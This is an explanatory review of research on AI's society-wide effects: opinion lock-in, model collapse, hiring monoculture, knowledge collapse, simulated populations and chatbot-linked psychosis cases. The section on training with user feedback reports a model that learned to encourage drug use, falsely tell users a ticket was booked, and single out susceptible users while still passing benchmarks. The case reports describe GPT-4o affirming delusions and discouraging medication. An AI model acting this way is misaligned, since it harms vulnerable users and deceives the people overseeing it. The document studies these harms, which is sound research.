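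A comparison of applicants who use ChatGPT with those who don't would miss effects that reach both groups. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and employers used to hire 60% of them and 20% of the rest. Once the cover letters look alike, employers hire 40% of able and less able applicants alike. A researcher who surveyed applicants at that point would find that ChatGPT users and non-users were equally likely to be hired, and might conclude that ChatGPT made no difference. Yet able applicants' chance of being hired would have fallen by a third, even for those who still wrote their own letters.

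## Small mathematical models of long-run effects

Galdin and Silbert used a model of a market to estimate what would happen if cover letters carried no information. Researchers use much smaller models for changes that might take decades. They can measure an effect exactly in a system of one or two equations, switch off one cause at a time, and run the system for as many rounds as they like. They can use such a model to show that an effect is possible, what conditions it needs, and what sign of it to look for in real data, but not to show that it is occurring.

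### Opinions that feed back

Suppose people's opinions on some question are numbers, and everyone asks the same chatbot about it. Each person moves a share *a* of the way towards the chatbot's answer. The developer then retrains the chatbot to give the users' average opinion, and the next round begins:

new opinion = (1 − a) × old opinion + a × average opinion

The average never changes, because the people above it move down by as much in total as the people below it move up. Each round, everyone's distance from the average shrinks to (1 − a) of what it was, so the spread of opinions does too. With a = 0.05, the spread after 20 rounds is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its starting value. The chatbot in this example represents its users perfectly, so a loss of variety doesn't require a biased chatbot.

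The main objection is that people also learn from their own lives. Suppose each person also moves a share *b* of the way back towards the view she would hold without the chatbot. Opinions then move closer together but do not converge on a single one, because the spread stops shrinking at b / (a + b) of its original size. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, 80% of the spread remains however long the process runs.

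Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a version in which people can become certain of something false. Everyone tries to estimate the same unknown quantity and keeps taking noisy measurements of it. Users tell the chatbot what they believe and how sure they are, and the chatbot combines these beliefs and reports the result. Users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then learns their inflated confidence, and they count it again. With N − 1 users, the outcome depends on

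(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If the product is 1 or less, new measurements eventually correct early errors. If it is above 1, the double-counted evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, and the group locks in a false value.

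With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. This makes lock-in look almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users, but only if λ₁ stays the same as the number of users grows. If the chatbot averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it, λ₁ would be 1 / (N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

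In related simulations, a small language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the 0-to-1 scale. On one topic, the average moved from near the middle to about 0.9. The averaging equation can't produce such a shift, so the simulated people and their authority were doing something other than averaging.

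Qiu and colleagues ran a test on real conversations, using a year of WildChat data from about 167,000 users. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, mainly those related to morality, politics or religion. If new versions of GPT had learned from users and were feeding users' ideas back to them, variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrived. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could examine.

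The other results are weaker. Over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not. A new version may also change what people use a chatbot for, which would change the concepts in their messages without changing their opinions. The researchers say they are not yet certain what caused the drops.

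Feedback can also leave people better informed. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start from a standard model in which people average the views of those around them, and add an AI that learns from the population's beliefs and feeds its output back to them. Some ways of weighting the training data reliably improve what people learn if the AI updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates too quickly. Replacing several specialised AIs with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

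### Training on model output

In the averaging example, the chatbot had exact data on its users' opinions, but a real developer trains on a finite sample of text, some of it written by earlier models. The simplest version of this problem uses a normal distribution in place of a language model.

1. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1.
2. Calculate their mean and variance.
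3. Draw 100 new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, discard the old ones, and repeat.

The usual estimate of the variance, called maximum likelihood, is on average 1% too low with 100 numbers, because it measures distances from the sample's own mean. After t generations, therefore,

expected variance = 0.99ᵗ

which is 37% after 100 generations. At that variance, and if the centre has not moved, the share of numbers more than two original standard deviations from it drops from 4.6% to about 0.1%. The centre does move, though, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

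Variety disappears mainly because each generation is fitted to only a sample of the one before, not because of the 1% error. Correcting the error keeps the *expected* variance at 1, but only because a few runs end with a very high variance. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value, compared with 13% without the correction. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) simulates repeated runs of this kind, also with 100 samples per generation.

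Developers train on far more than 100 texts, but the larger sample does little to preserve rare facts. If a generation's training text mentions a fact three times on average, there is a 5% chance that it doesn't mention the fact at all. Once the fact is missing from the only training data, later generations can't recover it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes irreversible defects in the resulting models, an effect researchers call model collapse. The later dispute is partly over what the term means. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), some researchers mean a severe loss of accuracy that leaves a model useless, and others mean a variance that shrinks towards zero.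 A model could lose many rare facts and still be useful for most purposes.

The main objection is to step 3, which discards the old numbers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that keeping the original data prevents collapse. To see why with the normal distribution, suppose each generation adds 100 numbers to all the earlier ones and fits the whole collection. The k-th fit then lowers the expected variance by a fraction of only 1 / (100k²), because each new batch is a smaller share of the data than the one before. These losses total less than 2%, even over infinitely many generations.

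Other changes slow the decline. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyses training on a mixture of real and generated data, to see whether a fraction of the original is enough. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), each generation produces more data than the last. If the amount doubles every time, the expected squared error in the estimated mean never exceeds 2/n, where n is the size of the original sample.

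Developers have good reason to keep old text, so the version in which each generation of text replaces the last poorly describes what they do. But old text can't contain later discoveries, and models now help write much of the new text. The danger is therefore more realistic for recent, rarely mentioned facts than for old, well-known text such as Shakespeare's works.

### Many employers, one screener

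Suppose five employers each reject 20% of applicants. If they decide independently, all five reject the same person with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If all five use the same screening model with the same criteria, the probability is 20%. Each employer rejects as many people as before, so an audit of any one of them would find no change.

Human employers don't decide independently either, since they look for similar qualifications and share some prejudices, so the real increase would be smaller than the jump from 0.03% to 20%. But even if the five make a common decision on only a quarter of applicants and decide independently on the rest, about 5% of applicants are still rejected by all five.

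*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a screener can hurt employers too, even if the screener is more accurate than their own staff. In a small example, there are three candidates, one good and two useless. A human evaluator ranks the good one first 40% of the time, second 30% and third 30%. The software is slightly better, with 45%, 26% and 29%. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

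| Who uses the software | Chance of hiring the good candidate |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 36.5% each |
| One firm | 39.9% for that firm, 35.1% for the other |
| Both firms | 35.5% each |

Each firm is better off using the software whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. When the software is wrong about the top candidate, the firm that hires second must use the same faulty ranking, whereas a separate evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for a broad class of rankings, this can happen at any level of human accuracy, but only if the software is just modestly better than human evaluators. If the software ranked the good candidate first or second 80% of the time, both firms would gain from it.

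Employers rarely all use the same system, so Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems that share some components fail the same people. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. This ratio is 1 for the five independent employers and 625 for the five that share a screener.

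Researchers used credit and US census data to train systems for different tasks, either on the same people's records or on separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally made the systems fail the same people more often, but error rates were nearly identical, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The researchers also expected more shared failures among systems built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. In the image experiments, however, systems trained from scratch shared the most failures.

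*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

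Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate real résumés and simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked at which stage of training makes models agree. They tested ten models, each before and after the further training that turns a model into an assistant, by having them choose between two invented applicants at a time. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model's preference were a coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The models excluded 5.6% before the further training and 17.3% after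 it.

Most of that increase came from the assistants agreeing more about qualifications, which may simply mean that they judged qualifications better. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants, and the assistants excluded 20.1% of older applicants compared with 14.5% of younger ones. The models were fairly small, and the applicants were short lists of traits, so these percentages may not apply to commercial hiring software.

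The strongest objection to the five-employer calculation is that firms have vacancies to fill. If 30 firms have one job each, they will hire 30 people whether or not they use the same model. Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with 60 applicants. When the firms shared one model, the successful applicants got jobs they liked more, because several firms wanted them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of total welfare in a hiring market with shared advice, and finds no sign of a grave risk in the kind of market it studies.

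When employers share a screening model, it changes who is left without a job much more than how many people are. An applicant whom the model ranks low will keep being rejected until the model changes, whereas someone rejected by employers who screen independently may be hired the next month.

### Cheap answers and shared knowledge

According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), Peterson (2025) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. As asking a chatbot becomes easier than going to a library, fewer people may come across what the chatbot leaves out.

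*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of a related worry. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can afford. People who work something out for themselves learn both, and the general part becomes available to everyone. An AI that gives good personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile. It is reasonable for each person to make less effort, but they don't take into account that this leaves everyone else with less general knowledge.

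A much simpler version shows how this could play out. Let K be the stock of general knowledge, which is 1 before AI arrives. Each year 5% of it becomes outdated, and the people who still make an effort replace some or all of that. If *s* is their share of the population,

next year's K = 0.95 × K + 0.05 × s

Someone who makes the effort gets a benefit of K, minus a personal cost that varies evenly between 0 and 0.5 across the population. Someone who relies on the AI gets q × K at no cost, where q measures how good the AI is. People make the effort when their personal cost is less than (1 − q) × K.

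Without AI, everyone makes the effort, knowledge stays at 1 and the average benefit per person is 0.75. With AI, everyone still makes the effort as long as q is below 0.5. If q rises to 0.8, only 40% make the effort at first, and knowledge starts to shrink by 3% a year. The average benefit initially rises to 0.84 because many people save themselves the effort. It drops below 0.75 in the fourth year and is 0.45 after 20 years, so researchers who ran a two-year experiment in such a society would conclude that AI helps.

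The full model by Acemoglu and colleagues has a similar threshold. If people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Below that level of accuracy, the model can have two stable outcomes, one with plenty of knowledge and one with none, and better AI makes it easier to fall into the second. People can therefore be better off with moderately accurate advice than with very accurate advice, and the researchers consider deliberately making advice less precise. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

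They cite studies of Wikipedia and of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, as evidence that the mechanism exists. Activity on Stack Overflow has fallen as people turn to chatbots, and Wikipedia has lost readers and contributions in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These findings support the claim that people contribute less, but they don't show that less knowledge is available, since many of the missing questions may have been repeats.

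*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how strongly effort responds to AI, which nobody has measured for this purpose, and on the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates new data, and find that unless it can fully replace human effort, knowledge still shrinks, but to a low level instead of zero. Similarly, in the simple version, if the AI with q = 0.8 added 0.015 to K each year, knowledge would settle at half its original level. If it added 0.03, no knowledge would be lost. How fast AI produces reliable new knowledge therefore matters as much as how much people's effort declines.

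The model also assumes that each generation consists of identical people who all make the same choice. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins argues that including overlapping generations would change the model's stability results, because older people who already have the knowledge could pass it on.

People may also check what they are told. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the finding that a population can gain nothing in the long run from easy copying, because the copied knowledge goes out of date. The paradox remained when they added an AI that tracks the population's average, but disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer had failed. Correcting answers this way works for a recipe or a piece of code, but less well for advice whose failure nobody notices.

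### What makes a simplified model informative

A model has to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues predicted which systems would fail the same people, and the image experiments proved them partly wrong, which makes their other results more convincing. Knowledge collapse is harder to test because a narrowing of knowledge could have many causes. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that articles also become alike when their writers all rely on Google's top results. It adds that AI-text detectors would miss an article that someone wrote herself after asking ChatGPT what to include. A more specific prediction is that variety will shrink most on subjects where chatbots give confident answers, and hardly at all on subjects where they are of little use.

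It must also be possible to estimate a model's parameters. The averaging example's value for *a*, 5%, was arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. With *a* = 0.01, 82% of the spread remains after 20 rounds, and with *a* = 0.10, only 12%. A round also has no fixed length, so 20 rounds could take two years or sixty. Researchers could estimate *a* by asking people for their opinion before ordinary conversations with a chatbot and again some months later. The persuasion experiments can't be used for this estimate because their chatbots had instructions to persuade.

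The result should also hold when unsupported assumptions are changed. Mass rejection by similar screeners holds up fairly well. It still appeared when each simulated firm picked its own model, although the harm to applicants looks different once firms have a fixed number of jobs. The extreme form of model collapse does not hold up, because the variance hardly falls if developers keep their old data. In the knowledge model, even a small yearly contribution from AI turns a total collapse of knowledge into a partial one. A forecast that knowledge will disappear therefore deserves much less confidence than the narrower claim that people who get good answers for free will contribute fewer of their own.

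## Simulated people and laboratory groups as stand-ins for society

The mathematical models represented each person as one or two numbers, so they couldn't show people misreading a message or retelling it badly. To study behaviour like that, researchers build small societies of language models or real people. They can still run the same society many times and change one thing at a time, but they also have to show that its members behave enough like the people or models they represent. This is easier when a language model represents a deployed model than when it represents a person.

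### Passing a text along a chain

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the transmission chain in 1932 to study memory. As in the game of telephone, one person reads a story and retells it, and each later person reads and retells only the previous version. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how culture changes as people pass it on, use these chains because repetition makes small tendencies visible. If each person cuts 3% of the text, the loss is hard to notice after one retelling, but only 22% of the text remains after fifty.

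Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, replaced the people in the game with language models. Each model received a text and an instruction, then passed its output to a fresh copy of itself with the same instruction. The researchers used six models, 20 human-written starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. Automatic tools scored every text for toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty, with difficulty estimated from sentence length and the share of hard words.

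To measure drift, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line for each combination of model, instruction and property:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the whole chain many times would bring any starting score to I / (1 − s). They call this point an attractor and define its strength as 1 − |s|. Suppose difficulty is measured in the years of schooling a reader needs, and I is 9 and s is 0.4. After one chain, a text that starts at 5 ends at 11, and one that starts at 20 ends at 17. Further repetitions would bring both to 9 / 0.6 = 15.

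Toxicity fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Positivity changed little when the models rephrased texts, but changed more when they had more freedom. The pull was generally strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase". GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Testing only a single reply would sometimes have been misleading. When the instruction was to take inspiration, a Mistral model looked less toxic than the small Llama 3 after one step, but Llama's texts were much less toxic after nine.

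Texts can remain different from one another even when an attractor is strong in this sense. Strength measures how completely a chain loses the starting text's score, so a chain that assigned scores at random would have a strength of 1. For the Llama 3 models, positivity scores split into a high group and a low group. The four scores also don't measure ideas, so a story about a shipwreck could turn into one about a lighthouse without any score changing.

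Model chains resemble human ones in some ways. Perez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models, like people, tended to keep gender stereotypes and information about threats, and another in which models favoured factual information in a way that people do not. But few real texts pass through 50 models without people editing them along the way and choosing which ones to pass on.

Newer designs therefore include people. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, a 2025 experiment, participants elaborated on stories in networks of 25 positions, filled entirely by people, entirely by GPT-4o, or half by each. All participants got the same instruction, so the networks differed only in who filled them. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) divides the work into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and gives one of these jobs to a person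 and the rest to models. This is closer to how people use chatbots than a chain that repeats the same retelling task. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) uses only models in the chain, then has people read the output to measure how the changes affect their trust and judgement.

### Training a model on users who reward bad advice

Users tend to give a thumbs up to conversations that risk weakening their judgement. A developer could train a model directly on those ratings, but it would be unethical to do this with people in distress to find out how much harm results. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

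1. A small, safety-trained Llama 3 model talks to users played by another language model. Some want encouragement to return to drugs, for example, and others want to book a flight.
2. The simulated users rate the conversation.
3. Training makes replies like the popular ones more likely and replies like the unpopular ones less likely.
4. The updated model talks to more users, and the cycle repeats until satisfaction stops rising.

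At first, all the users rewarded harmful replies. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, and when its booking tool failed, it told users they had a ticket.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Each user's background text contained clues to their character, such as whether they were gullible or independent. The model learned to encourage harmful plans when the text contained clues associated with the 2%, and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the clues did not mention gullibility, so apparently any recognisable difference between the two kinds of user would be enough.

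This kind of harm is hard to see in an average. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and the trained model encourages a harmful plan with 90% of them and 1% of the others. The rate across all users is 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.8%, compared with perhaps 1% before training. A standard benchmark would show even less of the harm, because its prompts contain no clues about who is asking. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

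Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the ticket and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

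The simulated users gave bad ratings because the researchers told them to, so the experiment can't show how many real users would. It shows that if such users exist and the model can recognise them, it can learn to single them out during training even when they are rare. The reward signals that developers actually use may be harder to exploit. One that Anthropic's researchers tested neither favoured disempowering replies nor filtered them out.

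Later work supports part of the result. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real people's ratings led models to mislead those people about facts and code. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces the targeting when the model has access to users' traits, and contrasts it with training in which users' goals are hidden. In theory, a model that can't tell its users apart learns to please an average of them, which would spread unwarranted approval to everyone. Average results across users would reveal that more readily than they would reveal targeting. To find targeting in a deployed model, a developer would have to compare replies to the same request from different kinds of user.

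### Conventions among models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how models behave when they interact only with one another (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*). They had 24 copies of a model play a naming game, in which two copies at a time each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered its last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

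Some letters won more often than others, even when individual copies had no initial preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 copy with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. By its third game it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it did not treat the two letters alike when responding to past games. After failing with M and then Q, a copy chose M next in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q next in only 45%. Over repeated games, this asymmetry produced a group preference that testing single copies would not have revealed.

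The researchers also added copies that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn a convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in a similar experiment with people. If someone used such a simulation to estimate how many committed people it takes to change a social norm, the result would depend mainly on the choice of model. Ashery and colleagues did not intend their models to stand for people, and this spread is a good reason not to use them that way.

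Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may only be reproducing their training data, which probably includes decades of social science writing on coordination games. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the group would converge.

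*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original researchers, argues that recognising a game doesn't settle how a model will play it, and that players must still adapt to their partners' choices. Knowledge of the literature could explain why the groups converged, so the convergence is weak evidence that models develop conventions as people do. But that knowledge doesn't explain why M should beat Q, or why one model needs thirty times as many dissenters as another.

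### Copies of a thousand particular people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate specific individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, once after the interview and again two weeks later.

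People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues divided the simulations' accuracy by the participants' own consistency. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the simulations matched 69% of the participants' answers, and the participants matched 81% of their own when asked again. The ratio, 85%, is the figure that made the study well known.

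That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. A 2026 revision of the study provides several, using Claude Opus 5.5 and a somewhat different set of questions.

| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Correct | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 76% |
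| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting that everyone will give the most common answer scores 75% without any simulation. Simulations based on demographic details, the usual method, add almost nothing to that score. Simulations based on the interview close half of the remaining gap, and those based on both the interview and survey answers close about two-thirds. But in five economic games, where participants made decisions such as how much money to share, none of these simulations did noticeably better than predicting the average choice.

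The simulated people were also too alike. Even when they were based on interviews and survey answers, the standard deviation of their answers was 0.87 times that of real people's answers, and with demographic details alone it was 0.70 times. This matters for effects on people at the extremes, such as the 2.28% in the earlier example who were more than 2 SD lonelier than average. Even if a simulation got the average right, only 1.1% would be above the same threshold with 0.87 of the real spread, and only 0.2% with 0.70.

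Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with both the participants and the simulations. The best simulations overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, or 8.2 for those given only demographic details. A researcher who used the best simulations to plan a study of a true effect of 0.1 SD would expect 0.49 SD and recruit about 65 people per group, but detecting the true effect reliably would take 1,570 per group.

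### Whether the flaws can be fixed

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, list five problems with simulated people: too little variety, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, sycophancy, human-looking answers produced by nonhuman processes, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They think all five can be addressed. Their suggestions include basing simulated people on interviews instead of demographic labels, asking the model to predict as an expert instead of playing a role, and training it on social science data.

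The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues is the most direct evidence on this claim. Adding interviews and survey answers removed about half of the typical distortion, and training a smaller model on participants' answers removed about 69%. Neither remedy completely removed any distortion or made choices in the economic games realistic. Newer models were also not always better. Claude showed too little variety when it worked from demographic details, a problem that had been small in the older GPT-4o.

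Critics doubt that better design will be enough. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) distinguishes mistakes in how researchers use models from limits of the models themselves, and counts the lack of variety among the limits. Anthis and colleagues themselves describe a game from Gao and colleagues in which players pick a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus 20 more if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. People chose a wide range of numbers, with a median of 17, while the models almost always chose 19 or 20.

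The results of simulations can also change with the wording of the instructions, as Anthis and colleagues acknowledge. But Perez and colleagues found similar drift when they reworded their instructions, and the naming game gave similar results under different wordings. In those experiments, the choice of model mattered more than the wording.

How much these flaws matter depends on the use, and some uses don't treat a simulation as a measurement of society. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) tests questionnaires on simulated people and uses their reasoning to check whether different groups would understand a question in the same way. Real people answer the final version, so a mistake in the simulation does little harm. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses proposals to use simulations only to rank interventions or to choose which old findings to test again, because simulations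 overestimate the absolute size of effects. It adds that even the rankings are coarser than they look.

### Three tests

A simulation used to draw conclusions about society should first reproduce a known result, and many do. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments. It reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, which are effects that depend on a second factor, such as who the person is. That is a serious weakness if a deployed model mainly harms a vulnerable minority. According to *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), simulations may get the direction of an effect right but not its strength.

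Passing this test proves little, because the original paper may have been in the model's training data. A simulation that finds an effect in every experiment will also score well if most published experiments found one. In one of Park and colleagues' five experiments, the real participants showed no significant effect, but the simulations given only demographic details showed one.

Predicting results that are not yet public is harder. Anthis and colleagues report that Hewitt and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study of 70 survey experiments with representative American samples. After adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.91, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. The limited expert forecasts available were about as good as GPT-4's. Simulations have therefore passed the second test for the average effects of short survey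 experiments.

GPT-4's correlation of 0.91 makes its success look broader than it was. People could have achieved most of that correlation with common sense, and Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well GPT-4 did where people guessed wrong. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions that were all five times too large would still correlate perfectly with the truth. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes a related objection in its title, that simulated people can give realistic survey answers and still react wrongly when something changes. Outside survey experiments, simulated patients have misled researchers about how real people use a chatbot's health advice.

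The third test is to predict how people or institutions will change after a model's deployment. None of the simulations described here attempted it. Anthis and colleagues treat simulating a large policy change as a future use. In Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, Park's team likewise writes that such systems have some way to go before their use is reliable. Changes after deployment may take months and depend on friends, colleagues and employers, whereas a survey experiment takes minutes and involves one person at a time. Simulated societies with thousands of members exist, but *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) notes that their members can share the biases of a single underlying model, and that memory can deteriorate over long runs.

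The test also needs a comparison group, because a simulation could correctly predict that loneliness will rise even if chatbots aren't the cause. A developer could create one by giving a less sycophantic model to randomly chosen users. It would publish the simulation's prediction in advance, then later ask both these users and those with the usual model about the quarrels they had and whether they made up. The prediction should be more accurate than ordinary people's guesses, and it should get both the direction and the size of the effect right.

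## Incident reports and explanations drawn from outside the model

Incident reports involve real users, so they don't rely on simulated people behaving like real ones. Since 2025, doctors have published several case reports (detailed accounts of a single patient) about people who developed delusions while talking to a chatbot for hours or days. These reports are good evidence of how a chatbot can respond to someone who is losing touch with reality, but weak evidence that the chatbot made the person ill. They can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

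### Three patients

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, who died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. Its responses included a warning that it could not replace him, but also statements that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later, a psychiatric hospital admitted her with delusions, including that she could communicate with her brother. She recovered within a week on antipsychotic medication.

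Her chat logs show what the model wrote as the delusion formed, so the account doesn't depend on her memory. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped the delusion form. But she was also taking a prescription stimulant, had barely slept, and described herself as prone to magical thinking.

When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a symptom, they can stop the drug and see whether the symptom returns when the patient takes it again. Her relapse three months later, after she had gone back to ChatGPT, is not a clear test of this kind, because she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. She found the newer model, GPT-5, "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions returned largely without its encouragement, which suggests that such encouragement was not necessary, at least the second time.

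*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on the transcript of a long conversation between GPT-4o and a man in his thirties. He had become manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and slept about five hours in six nights. The model advised him to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it mostly affirmed his belief in a spiritual awakening. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually don't realise something is wrong, and praised him for checking.

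Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. There is better evidence that it influenced his decision to decline the antipsychotic prescribed by the emergency department. The model discouraged him from taking it, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he declined. But he might have declined anyway, since he refused the same medication again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of ChatGPT.

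*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot going back three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever, confusion and total insomnia, so a physical illness may have contributed.

All three patients had slept very little, which can bring on psychosis by itself. But lost sleep could also be one way chatbots do harm, since they keep replying all night.

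### Counting cases

To find out whether heavy chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis, researchers need to know how many heavy users became psychotic and how many did not, and the same two numbers for everyone else. Case reports describe only heavy users who became psychotic, and only a few of them.

Coincidence alone would produce many such cases. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first episode of psychosis each year, whether or not they use chatbots. Among 100 million users, that would be 20,000 people a year. If one in ten of them had talked to a chatbot at length in the days before, doctors could write 2,000 reports much like those above, although chatbots had caused none of the episodes. If chatbots raised every user's risk by a tenth, there would be 22,000 episodes instead of 20,000, and no one could detect the increase from case reports.

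Even with all four numbers, researchers would need to know whether the delusions or the heavy use came first, which chat logs could help establish. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study of such logs by the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford.

A study of Danish health records comes closer to measuring how common the problem is. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The notes covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and were written between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have worsened because of chatbot use. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the most common problems involved delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

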